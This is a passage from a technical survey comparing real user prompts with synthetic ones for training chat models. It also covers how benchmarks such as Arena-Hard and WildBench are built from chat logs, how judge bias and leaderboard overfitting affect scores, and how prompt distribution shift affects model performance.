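| Yu and colleagues, average of AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard | 5,000 | WildChat 46.8 | Self-Instruct 47.4, CoT-Self-Instruct 53.9 |
| The same, with filtered prompts | 5,000 | WildChat 50.7 | Self-Instruct 49.1, CoT-Self-Instruct 54.7 |
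| Dong and colleagues, AlpacaEval 2 | 20,000 | UltraFeedback 23.8 | Self-Instruct 21.7, SynPO 24.3 |

Ma and colleagues provide the best evidence for real prompts. The gaps of 0.59 and 0.68 are several times the variation of about 0.1 that they measured when they repeated the test. However, they shrank their own data by keeping the examples that a language model rated highest. In the first comparison, they used only the top-rated 11% of their data but all of the rival set. The second comparison is fairer because Magpie's creators had already filtered the rival set, and real prompts did better by a similar margin.

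A second problem applies to both rows. LMSYS-Chat-1M may contain MT-Bench questions, as the dataset's creators warned, and neither cleaning step that Ma and colleagues describe would remove them. MT-Bench has only 80 conversations, so a few leaked questions with good new answers could raise the score noticeably. Repeating the comparison with WildChat prompts, or on a newer test, would show how much of the lead remains.

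Real prompts also gave better results with two of the other three base models that Ma and colleagues tried, though the sizes and teachers differed in those comparisons. The exception was a 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, which scored 6.49 with LMSYS prompts and 6.85 with Magpie's. It did better with the LMSYS prompts on opening questions (7.50 against 7.16) but much worse on follow-ups (5.39 against 6.50). That version of Magpie has conversations with several turns, while the LMSYS conversations had been cut to one turn, so the lower overall score is better evidence about the effect of the cut than about the effect of who wrote the prompts.

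The clearest win for synthetic prompts is in CoT-Self-Instruct, where they scored 7.1 points higher than unfiltered WildChat prompts and 4.0 points higher after filtering. With online DPO, where the model keeps writing new answers during training, filtered synthetic prompts scored 67.1 and unfiltered WildChat prompts 63.1. But the synthetic prompts were seeded with a selection of good WildChat prompts, so these results compare real prompts with new ones modelled on the best of them. The filter was also stricter for the synthetic prompts, keeping the best of 32 candidates each time, whereas the WildChat selection had kept about one in five.

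Basic Self-Instruct gained much less from similar seeds. Without filtering, it scored 0.6 points higher than WildChat, but with filtering it scored 1.6 points lower, so the planning step seems to have been important.

Dong and colleagues found almost no difference between SynPO's synthetic prompts and prompts collected from UltraFeedback. Training on the synthetic prompts gave a length-controlled win rate half a point higher and a raw win rate 1.1 points lower (24.5 against 25.6). However, people didn't write all of the collected prompts, because UltraFeedback includes synthetic prompts from UltraChat and Evol-Instruct.

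These gaps are all small compared with the effect of changing the teacher. When Ma and colleagues replaced the best of the original LMSYS answers with answers from the larger Llama model, the MT-Bench score rose from 4.15 to 6.82. The teacher comparison in *WildChat-50m* supports the same conclusion.

Researchers still use both kinds of prompt. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) builds its training data by pairing 250,333 LMSYS prompts with new answers. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026), like the studies above, keeps the training method fixed and compares ways of constructing the prompts, but it compares its approach only with other strategies for synthesising or editing data. Its results can help a developer choose a generator, but not decide whether to use synthetic prompts in the first place.

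### Diversity and repetition

Real logs contain repeated prompts because of bots, templates and a few very active users, while synthetic prompts repeat because the model overuses certain patterns. Lambert and colleagues call this overuse mode collapse and tried to prevent it with their 250,000 personas. Deleting a bot's requests leaves a varied log, but if a generator produces little variety, deleting the repeats leaves a small dataset.

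Dong and colleagues measured diversity by converting 1,000 prompts from each source into embeddings $e_1, \dots, e_n$ and calculating how similar each one was, on average, to all the others:

$$\bar{s}_i = \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{j \neq i} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

SynPO's prompts were less similar to one another on average than those of UltraFeedback, Self-Instruct and UltraChat. This shows that they covered a wider range of subjects, as expected, since the keywords come from random web pages, but not that they contained fewer repeats. If the average similarity is 0.1 and every prompt in a sample of 1,000 has an exact copy, the copies raise the average by only about $0.9/999$, or less than 0.001. A low average similarity is no sign of realism either, since prompts made of random words might well have a lower average than any of these datasets.

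Xu and colleagues mapped prompt embeddings in two dimensions and found that Magpie covered the whole area occupied by three synthetic datasets, Alpaca, Evol-Instruct and UltraChat. Neither study compared its prompts with WildChat or LMSYS-Chat-1M in this way, so they don't show whether generated prompts are as varied as what people ask.

The effect of adding more data is perhaps a better guide. Increasing Magpie-Air from 300,000 to 3 million unfiltered examples raised the AlpacaEval score only from 22.0 to 23.0 and the Arena-Hard score from 15.8 to 16.1. The new prompts may have resembled the old ones, or the model may have had little left to learn from the teacher model. GenQA, another synthetic dataset, has 6.5 million conversations but scored lower than ShareGPT on both tests.

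### The case for real prompts

Real users ask for things that a developer would not think to include in a list of topics, and they ask in ways that models don't imitate well. NVIDIA had to give its simulated users explicit personalities and then delete polite phrases such as "Thank you for" to make their messages sound like real questions. Xu and colleagues found that models writing follow-up messages sometimes stopped writing as the user, especially the smaller of their two models.

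Quality filters can make this worse. Magpie's filter uses a model to rate how clear, specific and coherent each prompt is. A question with half the details missing would rate poorly, but chatbots often get such questions and have to learn when to guess and when to ask. Magpie's mix of requests also clearly differs from what WildChat's users wanted, although Xu and colleagues consider it close to what users want in practice. Over half of Magpie-Pro's prompts were requests for information, whereas most of the WildChat sample described earlier was creative writing or help with writing.

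The evidence that realistic wording improves a model is weaker than the argument for it. A model trained on Magpie-Pro beat models trained on WildChat and ShareGPT in every category of WildBench, a test of 1,024 tasks from real conversations. Magpie-Pro's newer answers probably helped there too, but training on unrealistic prompts evidently did not prevent the model from handling real ones.

Synthetic prompts have a smaller cost advantage over real ones than Magpie's low cost suggests. Magpie produces a thousand examples for $0.12 with the smaller Llama model and $1.10 with the larger one, far less than paying people to write them, but nearly all of that money pays for the answers. For the million examples from the larger model, writing the prompts took 3.5 hours on a server with four graphics processors, and answering them took 150 hours. A developer who downloads a log of real prompts and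 generates new answers therefore spends almost the same on computing, but also has to clean the log.

### The case for synthetic prompts

Developers can generate synthetic prompts for skills that users rarely call for. People seldom ask for an answer in exactly three paragraphs, so a log would contain few prompts of that kind, but Lambert and colleagues generated almost 30,000. For reinforcement learning, the generator can also supply the correct answer, which chat logs could not easily provide because users who ask a hard question usually don't know the answer. Yu and colleagues had a small model write reasoning problems with short final answers, then discarded those where the answer disagreed with the majority of the model's later attempts. Training on 10,000 of the remaining problems gave an average score of 58.7 on four mathematics and science tests, compared with 54.2 for 893 synthetic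 problems and 44.6 for the 893 curated questions that had served as seeds.

The same applies to languages with few logged conversations. Ma and colleagues tried a compromise for Japanese, machine-translating the LMSYS prompts and having a model answer them in Japanese. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the translated prompts with Gemma 2's answers scored 5.64 on a Japanese version of MT-Bench, compared with 3.85 after training on a Japanese Self-Instruct dataset from GPT-4. It still did poorly on questions about Japanese history and manners, which American or European users of an English chatbot would have had little reason to ask about.

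Privacy favours synthetic prompts more decisively, because an invented user cannot be identified or withdraw consent. A generator can still reproduce personal details from real seed prompts or memorised training data, so it is worth searching for them. Synthetic data can also contain much less harmful content. A safety classifier flagged less than 1% of Magpie's examples as potentially harmful, compared with about 5% of conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, though the two figures come from different detectors. The drawback is that such data gives a model few harmful requests to learn to refuse. A model trained on Magpie-Pro refused 80% of jailbreaks in one test, while Meta's own chat version of Llama 3 refused 93%. Meta's model had much more training of every kind, but a developer who relies on Magpie would still be wise to add safety prompts.

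Using synthetic prompts only partly avoids test-set contamination, because the model that generates them can reproduce test questions from its training data. Synthetic prompts therefore need the same contamination checks as real ones.

Developers can also combine real and synthetic prompts, as in Tülu 3, Nemotron-4 and Re-Wild, but there is little direct evidence that this works better than using either kind alone. When Dong and colleagues mixed SynPO's prompts with collected ones, the raw AlpacaEval win rate rose to 29.4, from 24.5 and 25.6 for the separate sets, but the length-controlled rate was 23.4, slightly lower than for either set alone. The model had probably learned to write longer answers. The mixture did better than either set by both measures when they used a simpler method of making preference pairs, in which a reward model ranked five answers to each prompt. The length-controlled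 rate was then 14.2 for the mixture, 9.2 for SynPO's prompts and 7.8 for the collected ones.

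## Building Arena-Hard and other test sets from user prompts

After training a model on user prompts, a developer needs to find out whether it answers users better than before. Knowledge tests such as MMLU don't measure this. Having people vote between two answers comes closest to measuring it, but is too slow and expensive to repeat for every version of a model. As a compromise, developers usually take real prompts from a log, have the model answer them, and use an LLM judge to compare each answer with another model's.

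A random sample of prompts makes a poor test because many are greetings or other trivial messages that almost any chat model can answer. Zheng and colleagues measured this problem in 2023, using votes from Chatbot Arena. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo rate prompts from 1 to 10 for how well they would test a model, then took 50 prompts rated above 8 and 50 rated below 2. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 Turbo on 52% of the high-rated prompts but only 22% of the low-rated ones. They used the same approach to build a small benchmark, Arena-Hard-200, from prompts that three models had all rated 9 or higher.

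### How BenchBuilder chooses 500 prompts

Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, turned the idea into an automated procedure, BenchBuilder, and used it to make the benchmark now known as Arena-Hard. It works as follows:

1. Start with 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena and remove duplicates, conversations with several turns, and anything not in English.
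2. Convert each prompt to an embedding and group prompts that lie close together. This produced about 4,000 topics, which a language model then named.
3. Have GPT-4-Turbo give each prompt one point for each of seven qualities.
4. Discard prompts with fewer than 6 points and topics whose prompts average less than 5. More than 500 topics survived.
5. Pick 250 of those topics at random and take two prompts from each.

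The table shows scores for three prompts. Li and colleagues published the first and last prompts and their scores as examples. The middle column gives plausible scores for the sourdough question.

| Quality | "Yo, what up my brother" | The sourdough question | A physics problem about an accelerating aeroplane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | No | No | Yes |
| Domain knowledge | No | Yes | Yes |
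| Complexity | No | No | Yes |
| Problem-solving | No | Yes | Yes |
| Creativity | No | No | No |
| Technical accuracy | No | No | Yes |
| Real-world application | No | Yes | Yes |
| Total | 0 | 3 | 6 |

The aeroplane problem passes, and its topic barely passes, with an average of exactly 5.0. (An earlier post by LMArena, the organisation that now runs Chatbot Arena, gives the topic cut-off as 6.) The topic rule also discards good prompts that are grouped with trivial ones.

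A cut-off of six is strict. When GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75,000 Arena prompts on the same qualities, 17.9% had at least six and only 0.2% had all seven. So nearly every prompt that passes probably lacks exactly one quality, often creativity, the rarest of the seven.

Li and colleagues estimated the cost of the scoring from an average of 250 tokens per prompt and GPT-4-Turbo's price at the time:

$$200{,}000 \times 250 \text{ tokens} \times \frac{\$10}{1{,}000{,}000 \text{ tokens}} = \$500$$

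With the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 as the scorer, the same calculation gives $45. The formula has no separate term for the explanations the scorer writes before each decision, so the actual cost may have been higher. It would still be a small fraction of the more than $120,000 it cost to have experts write GPQA's 500 science questions.

To check the scorer, Li and colleagues compared GPT-4-Turbo's labels on 200 prompts with the majority vote of three other models and found 85.6% agreement. This shows that strong models apply the seven criteria in much the same way, but not that people would apply them that way too.

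### Measuring whether a test works

In the first version of Arena-Hard, GPT-4-Turbo compares a model's answer to each prompt with one from a fixed baseline model, GPT-4-0314. The judge first writes its own answer, then chooses one of five verdicts, from strongly preferring one answer to strongly preferring the other. It sees every pair twice, in opposite orders, because judges can favour whichever answer comes first. Evaluating a model takes 1,000 judgments and costs about $20. A Bradley-Terry model, which estimates competitors' relative strength from pairwise results, converts the verdicts into a win rate against the baseline. Repeating the calculation on random resamples of the judgments gives a 95% confidence interval.

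Li and colleagues define separability as the share of model pairs whose confidence intervals don't overlap. On their leaderboard, GPT-4o mini's interval runs from 72.4 to 76.8 and the largest Llama 3.1's runs from 66.9 to 71.5, so the test separates these two. Gemini 1.5 Pro's interval, 69.9 to 74.5, overlaps both.

A test could separate models confidently and still put them in the wrong order. Agreement with confidence checks the order against a reference ranking, in this case the one from Chatbot Arena's human votes. Let $R$ be the set of model pairs that the reference can separate. Then

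$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{(i,j) \in R} a_{ij}$$

where $a_{ij}$ is 1 if the test confidently gives the same order, −1 if it confidently gives the opposite order, and 0 if it cannot separate the pair. (Li and colleagues describe an average over all pairs, but on that definition agreement could never exceed separability, and some of their figures do. The version here follows LMArena's post.)

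The table compares several tests on these two measures, mostly using the same 20 models. The last three rows come from a cheaper run with one judgment per prompt.

| Test | Prompts | Separability | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 500 | 87.4% | 90.9% |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 805 | 83.2% | 82.5% |
| MT-Bench | 160 | 22.6% | 26.6% |
| Wild-Hard-Auto | 250 | 86.7% | 88.6% |
| Random WildChat prompts | 250 | 75.6% | 36.4% |
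| Arena-Hard, judged once | 500 | 80.5% | 84.2% |
| Random Arena prompts, first sample | 500 | 74.7% | 57.5% |
| Random Arena prompts, second sample | 500 | 76.3% | 66.1% |

Arena-Hard separated 166 of the 190 possible pairs of 20 models, while MT-Bench separated only 43. Random Arena prompts also separated about three quarters of the pairs, so most of Arena-Hard's advantage over MT-Bench on this measure seems to come from having more prompts and comparing answers in pairs. Filtering the prompts added only four to six points of separability.

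Filtering mainly improved the order in which the test ranked models. BenchBuilder produced Wild-Hard-Auto from 150,000 WildChat prompts, taking two from each of the 125 best topics. The test's agreement with the Arena was 88.6%, against 36.4% for the same number of random WildChat prompts. If the random set separated 75.6% of the pairs in $R$, a net agreement of 36.4% means that it ordered about 56% of the pairs correctly and 20% the wrong way round. About a quarter of the pairs it separated were therefore in the opposite order to the Arena's ranking.

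These contradictions may not be errors. WildChat's users wanted a lot of creative writing, and the best model for stories may not be the one that Arena voters prefer. The reference ranking reflects the Arena's mix of requests, so a test with many stories could agree poorly with it and still rank models accurately for WildChat's users. But random prompts from the Arena itself also produced rankings that agreed less well with the reference than Arena-Hard's did, and a different mix of requests can't explain that. Trivial prompts probably do add noise, or let the judge decide on style.

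### The tilt towards technical tasks

A filter based on problem-solving, technical accuracy and well-defined output will select many programming prompts. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their seven qualities may favour technical subjects. One low-scoring topic in their data was "Flirty Texting Strategies", though users who ask about it may well care how good the answer is. The sourdough question would also fail the filter, so a developer who trained on WildChat to improve everyday advice might not see that improvement in their Arena-Hard score.

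*WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) classified more than 57% of Arena-Hard as coding and debugging. To avoid this imbalance, the researchers built their own test from WildChat tasks. Three models rated each task's difficulty, and the researchers removed only the tasks that all three rated easy. They then sampled tasks so that the mix of categories resembled the original log's, and human reviewers removed tasks that made no sense. WildBench also includes conversations with up to four earlier turns, which Arena-Hard leaves out.

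WildBench's judge uses a checklist of 5 to 10 questions written for each task. For an essay about the G20 summit, one question is whether the text has more than 1,200 words. WildBench also compares each model with three baselines of different strengths rather than one, so a weak model doesn't lose every comparison. Lin and colleagues report that WildBench's scores had a correlation of 0.98 with Arena ratings among the top models, compared with 0.91 for Arena-Hard. A test can evidently keep a natural mix of tasks and still match human votes if it removes the easy tasks.

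### Correcting the judge's biases

Li and colleagues measured how much a judge's preference for long answers can raise a score. When they instructed the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to explain everything in as much detail as possible, its Arena-Hard score rose from 44.5 to 53.5.

Their remedy, style control, adds the differences in style to the Bradley-Terry model. If $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are the strengths of the two models and $z$ holds the differences between their answers in length, headings, bold text and lists, then

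$$P(\text{first answer wins}) = \sigma(\beta_1 - \beta_2 + \gamma \cdot z)$$

Fitting $\gamma$ estimates how much style influences the judge, and the ranking then uses only the strengths. Style differences are relative. The length difference, for example, is $(l_1 - l_2)/(l_1 + l_2)$ before rescaling, so answers of 20 and 40 tokens count as much further apart than answers of 500 and 520.

With style control, the detailed version of Llama scored 39.8 and the ordinary one 41.7, so asking for detail no longer helped. Li and colleagues conclude that nobody can game the corrected score through length or formatting. Their results support this for raising a score, but a version of Llama told to use as much formatting as possible fell to 34.9, so the correction can also penalise a model for its style. WildBench has a simpler rule, which turns a slight win into a tie if the winning answer is longer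 by more than a set number of characters.

Judges may also favour models from their own developer. GPT-4-Turbo ranked five OpenAI models an average of 0.6 places higher than human voters did, and four Claude models 0.8 places lower. Combining its verdicts with Gemini 1.5 Pro's put the OpenAI models 0.4 places lower than the voters did, and the Claude models 0.4 places higher. These biases are small, and nine models are too few to measure them well, but the combined judges also agreed slightly more with the voters overall (91.5% instead of 90.9%).

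### The second version and its use in 2026

Top scores on the first version were approaching the maximum. In the Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* record, OpenAI's o1-mini, from September 2024, already scores 79%. A fixed baseline becomes less useful as models improve, because two models that both beat it almost every time are hard to tell apart.

Version 2, from 2025, has 500 new hard prompts and a separate set of 250 creative writing prompts (*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, 2026). The hard set uses o3-mini as its baseline. Adding creative writing partly addresses the complaint about technical tasks, but the hard set has become more technical. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, counts 253 coding prompts and 247 mathematics prompts in it, so neither set would include the sourdough question.

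The judge also changed, and the choice of judge matters more than it did in the first version. The official configuration uses Gemini 2.5, with GPT-4.1 as an alternative. *RLBFF* (2025), which presents a method for training on human feedback, reports that GPT-4.1 ranked OpenAI models in all of the top seven places and rated Gemini 2.5 Pro only slightly above GPT-4.1 mini. On Chatbot Arena at the time, people ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro 1st and GPT-4.1 mini 34th. The paper therefore uses the Gemini judge. It also leaves out style control, whose scores its researchers could not reproduce, possibly because the correction depends on which other models are in the calculation.

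Not all papers use the new version. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (October 2025) still compares models with GPT-4-0314. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (September 2026) uses version 2's creative prompts but has a judge rate answers from 1 to 10 for creativity, relevance and language. Both set-ups and the standard version 2 produce "Arena-Hard" results, but the numbers are not comparable. Readers need to know the version, baseline, judge and style setting to interpret a score.

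Yorke tested how repeatable the scores are. She kept the 500 hard prompts and the answers from GPT-4.1 mini and the o3-mini baseline fixed, then ran GPT-4.1 as the judge three times with the same instructions and its temperature set to zero. GPT-4.1 mini's average score varied by only about a point. But between any two runs, the verdict changed between a win, a loss and a tie on an average of 21.2% of the prompts. Changes for and against GPT-4.1 mini mostly cancelled out.

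This is reassuring for ranking two models that are far apart, but less so for models that are close together, because the three identical runs placed GPT-4.1 mini 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28. It also suggests that single verdicts are risky as preference data, since a second run might reverse or erase many of the labels. Yorke deliberately chose two models of similar strength, so the rate of change would probably be lower for a strong answer paired with a weak one. When the judge's first verdict on a prompt was a tie, 43.4% of outcomes changed on a rerun, compared with about 5% for the clearest preferences.

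### Training on the Arena and testing on the Arena

Even if a developer who trains on Arena prompts removes every exact Arena-Hard question, the training and test prompts still come from visitors to the same website, with the same interests and habits.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) tested how much this helps. They fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model from Cohere, the company where several of them work. Each copy trained for the same number of steps, with 0%, 30% or 70% of its examples from Chatbot Arena and the rest from Cohere's own mix of instructions, multilingual text, mathematics and code. GPT-4o then compared each model's answers to the 500 Arena-Hard prompts with those of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

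| Share of Arena data | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, while the MMLU score fell slightly. Singh and colleagues concluded that the benefit of Arena data is highly specific and could amount to overfitting, where a model learns the peculiarities of its training data at the expense of anything more general. They were especially concerned because companies don't have equal access to this data. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it.

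LMArena's organisers objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that Arena-Hard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with an LLM judge and no human votes, so a gain there does not show that a model would rise on the live leaderboard. That is a fair correction to claims about the leaderboard, but it gives little reassurance to developers who report Arena-Hard scores. The Decoder, a news site, quoted another statement in which the organisers said that if data helps models optimise for millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing".

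### Better service or adaptation to the test?

A flat MMLU score is weak evidence that the improvement was narrow, because training might make a model much better at explaining, planning or giving advice without raising its MMLU score at all.

The experiment also lacks a comparison with chat data from another source. Adding Arena data put ordinary chat and its answers into the mix, and any large set of conversations might have helped. When Ai2 added WildChat to a mix for OLMo 2, the AlpacaEval score more than tripled, although AlpacaEval's questions don't come from WildChat. In the Cohere experiment, raising the share of Arena data from 0% to 30% increased the win rate by 19.2 points, while going from 30% to 70% added only 7.2, as one would expect if the model first learned how to chat and then had less left to learn. Training a fourth model with 30% WildChat data, or testing the existing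 three on WildBench, would have shown how much of the gain was specific to the Arena.

*How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?* (Dominguez-Olmedo, 2025) distinguishes training on the test set, which is clearly wrong, from training on the test task, which can be a legitimate way to improve. If people want good answers to Arena-style questions, it makes sense to train models on such questions. Scores then become unfair mainly when some developers can do this much more than others, so Dominguez-Olmedo proposes releasing all of the Arena's data. This would make rankings fairer, but it would not show whether the top-ranked model is also better for people who never use the Arena.

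Adaptation can go too far. In April 2025, Meta's entry on the leaderboard was an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick customised to suit human preferences, not the version that people could download. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), the Arena team wrote that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) records that, since September 2025, the site has marked the scores of models tested anonymously before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

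A gain is more likely to mean that a model serves users better if it also appears on prompts from a different site, remains after style control, and persists when people rather than an LLM judge compare the answers. The judge should also differ from any model that ranked the training data, because otherwise the student may score higher only by having learned that judge's preferences.

### Holding out prompts by user, date and topic

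A developer with a single log can still make a reasonably fair test by dividing the log carefully. Splitting individual prompts at random is not enough, because one of the many requests for Meredith Lexington stories would land in training and another in the test. Training on almost the same request would then inflate the model's score.

Splitting by user puts all of one person's conversations in either the training set or the test set. In WildChat, that means splitting by hashed address. These addresses identify people imperfectly, so it is safer to also remove near-duplicates across the split. Lin and colleagues went further for WildBench and kept only one conversation per device.

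A split by date uses older prompts for training and newer ones for testing, which is closer to what happens when a company releases a model. The two sets still overlap, because users repeat prompts. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the Arena prompts they received in December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025, or 9% counting near-copies. LMArena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* reports that about 75% of each day's prompts differ significantly from any on earlier days, so roughly a quarter do not. Many of the repeats are greetings, which a test does not need. A developer without a private chatbot could make such a split from public logs by training on LMSYS-Chat-1M, from 2023, and testing on the 140,000 conversations that LMArena (2025) released from April to July 2025. But a change in score would then also reflect changes in who uses the site.

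To split by topic, the developer clusters the prompts, as in BenchBuilder, and holds out entire clusters. If the training data contains no baking questions, the sourdough question tests whether training on other subjects has made the model better at giving advice. This is the hardest of the three tests and the least like ordinary use, since a deployed model will mostly receive prompts on familiar topics. A small gain on this test doesn't mean the training failed.

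Using all three at once is expensive but informative. Suppose a log has a million prompts, and the developer holds out 10% of users, the latest 10% of prompts and 10% of topics. If these overlap only by chance, the prompts divide as follows:

| Prompts | Share of the log | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Training: nothing held out | $0.9^3$ | 729,000 |
| New users only | $0.1 \times 0.9^2$ | 81,000 |
| New dates only | $0.1 \times 0.9^2$ | 81,000 |
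| New topics only | $0.1 \times 0.9^2$ | 81,000 |
| New users, dates and topics | $0.1^3$ | 1,000 |

The remaining 27,000 are new in two ways. The developer loses about 27% of the training data but can now see whether a gain carries over to new users and new topics. A gain that disappears with new users suggests the model learned a few people's habits or templates. A gain that holds for new users but not for new topics suggests it learned about particular subjects.

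Each test set needs two samples, one filtered for difficulty and one random. The filtered sample distinguishes similar models better, while the random one shows whether the model has become worse at the simple requests that the filter removes. Keeping the held-out prompts out of any public release also helps. Lin and colleagues arranged with the WildChat team to withhold WildBench's tasks from the public log so that developers training on WildChat would not accidentally train on the test.

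## How well logged prompts represent later users

Prompt distribution shift is the difference between the prompts a model is trained on and those that arrive later. A log covers only the people who used one free service during one period, and a developer usually wants to serve different people. Testing on held-out users, dates and topics shows how a model handles unfamiliar parts of that log, but not how it handles people who never used the service.

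### Who came to the free chatbots

WildChat's visitors found its chatbots on Hugging Face, so they were probably more technical than most chatbot users. *AI Fiction in the Wild* suggests that free access and looser usage limits than ChatGPT's may also have attracted people with less money, people in countries where ChatGPT was banned, and people seeking explicit or prohibited material. Many visitors to Chatbot Arena came to test models.

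Hicke and Tomlinson compared WildChat with the conversations of 11,905 people who used Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024. Among people active on ten days or fewer, creative writing made up 21.6% of WildChat use and 3.5% of Copilot use, programming made up 14.5% and 5.1%, and food and drink made up 0.9% and 2.6%. WildChat's overall mix of subjects was closer to that of Copilot's most active users than to that of its occasional users.

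Copilot belongs to a search engine, so it isn't a neutral standard. At the start of the study period, 62.4% of its conversations were simple factual lookups. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) is a better guide to ordinary use. It classifies a representative sample of conversations from ChatGPT's consumer service. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing accounted for nearly 80% of them. Use outside work had grown from 53% to more than 70% of all messages. Programming accounted for only 4.2%, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*.

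*How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) applied the same categories to 37,845 WildChat conversations from Australia and compared the results with OpenAI's worldwide figures.

| | WildChat, Australia | ChatGPT, worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Related to work | 61.1% | 37.3% |
| User wants the chatbot to produce something | 74.8% | 39.8% |
| User wants information or advice | 13.9% | 42.1% |
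| Practical guidance | 14.7% | 28.8% |
| Writing | 33.2% | 28.1% |
| Self-expression, including small talk and role play | 16.7% | 7.5% |

They suggest that the differences may reflect how Australians use ChatGPT, though they warn that the comparison isn't controlled. WildChat itself seems a more likely cause, because the share of conversations related to work was above the worldwide figure in all five countries sampled. In samples of 8,000 WildChat conversations from each of the four countries other than Australia, that share ranged from 40.9% in the United Kingdom to 83.8% in China. Some of the gap may also arise because OpenAI counts messages, while the Australian figures are based on conversations.

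Self-expression in the Australian data rose from under 10% for most of 2023 and 2024 to 60% in June 2025. Ma, Gero and colleagues think users may have been turning to the chatbot for more personal matters. But Hicke and Tomlinson found 200,698 WildChat conversations from this later period that began with the same instructions to play a character called Zexy in an online game's group chat. A classifier could easily label those as small talk or role play. The Australian conversations labelled as greetings and chitchat averaged 1.05 turns, so they look more like automated requests than personal conversations.

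### A few people with a great many stories

A small group of users can greatly change the mix of requests in a log. *AI Fiction in the Wild* found that 34% of the English conversations in the first WildChat release asked for fiction, but the share fell to 7.1% when only one conversation per user was counted. Two percent of the fiction users, or about 200 people by the study's estimate, produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations.

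In *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026) found 275,635 story prompts from 14,404 hashed IP addresses in the larger WildChat collection, including the conversations flagged as toxic. The mean was 19 story prompts per address, but the median was 2. A language model labelled 43.5% of the story prompts as explicit, compared with 8.5% of WildChat overall. Story prompts made up 10.8% of the English prompts with at least 20 words, a much smaller share than in the earlier study, which used a broader definition of fiction and counted conversations from an earlier period.

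These writers also revise their prompts constantly. Deshmukh and colleagues matched each revised prompt with the version it came from and found that, in 94.2% of the pairs, the two versions were in different conversations. One person's drafts therefore look like separate requests.

Other large groups of conversations also had a single purpose. *WildVis* (2024), which presents a tool for exploring chat logs, shows a cluster of requests for Midjourney image-generation prompts in WildChat and a cluster of chemistry conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. In WildChat-4.8M, one Midjourney template accounts for 4.55% of the conversations, and all frequently repeated templates together account for 39%.

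A developer has to choose between sampling one prompt per user, which gives every user the same influence, and sampling conversations at random, which reflects the work the service did. If the new product will also have users who write a lot of fiction, removing nearly all of it from the dataset would be a mistake. For most products, though, a random sample of WildChat gives far too much weight to the tastes of a few hundred people.

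### LENS: training on one group and testing on another

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, tested how much these differences matter. Their framework, LENS, uses 479,000 English opening prompts from the 2024 WildChat release, with the logged answers. They divided the data in three ways:

- **Time.** They sorted the prompts by date into 12 equal parts, which they call months. One model might train on months 0 to 3 and take a test from month 7.
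- **User group.** They grouped hashed addresses by when they first appeared and how many prompts they sent per day. Eight groups had enough data.
- **Place.** They used nine regions, including California, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo.

This gave 27 training sets and 192 pairings of a training set with a test group (64 for time, 56 for user groups and 72 for places). Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned three base models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 14B) on each training set, producing 81 models.

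Each model and an "oracle" then answered 100 prompts from the test group, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better. The oracle was the same base model fine-tuned on other prompts from the test group, which in the example above came from months 0 to 7.

To measure how different two sets of prompts were, Seegmiller and Preum used several methods, of which MAUVE separated the groups best. MAUVE converts prompts to embeddings, sorts them into clusters and compares how much of each set falls into each cluster. Suppose the training set is half stories and half code, and the new users send half stories and half recipes. The score falls both because the code is no longer needed and because the recipes are missing from training. More exactly, for distributions $P$ and $Q$, the method forms mixtures

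$$R_\lambda = \lambda P + (1-\lambda)Q$$

and measures how far $P$ and $Q$ each lie from the mixture as $\lambda$ moves from 0 to 1. It then combines these distances into one score, which is close to 1 for very similar sets and close to 0 for very different ones. A score of 0.54 doesn't mean that 54% of the prompts match.

The table averages the results over the three base models.

| Split | MAUVE | Lost to the oracle | Won | Tied |
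|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |
| Random samples of the log | 0.96 | – | – | – |

The average loss rate was 73%, meaning that GPT-4o preferred the oracle's answer in 73% of the comparisons. The loss rate doesn't measure how much worse the other answers were, so a model whose answers were always very slightly worse than the oracle's could lose every comparison and still be useful.

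The splits also differed greatly, which the average doesn't show. Excluding ties, models trained on older prompts lost about 54% of the time, a mild disadvantage that grew as the gap between training and testing widened. The time comparison was less demanding by design, because the oracle's training period always included the older model's. Even so, the result suggests that a log doesn't become useless within a year.

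### Why the largest losses are hard to interpret

The result for the user groups is puzzling because they were more alike than the time periods by MAUVE, yet the loss rate was twice as high. The overlap in the time split explains some of this, but probably not all. WildLlama and Vicuna were trained on entirely different logs and still tied in about half of their comparisons, so it would be strange if two groups within WildChat differed so much more in their effect on a model.

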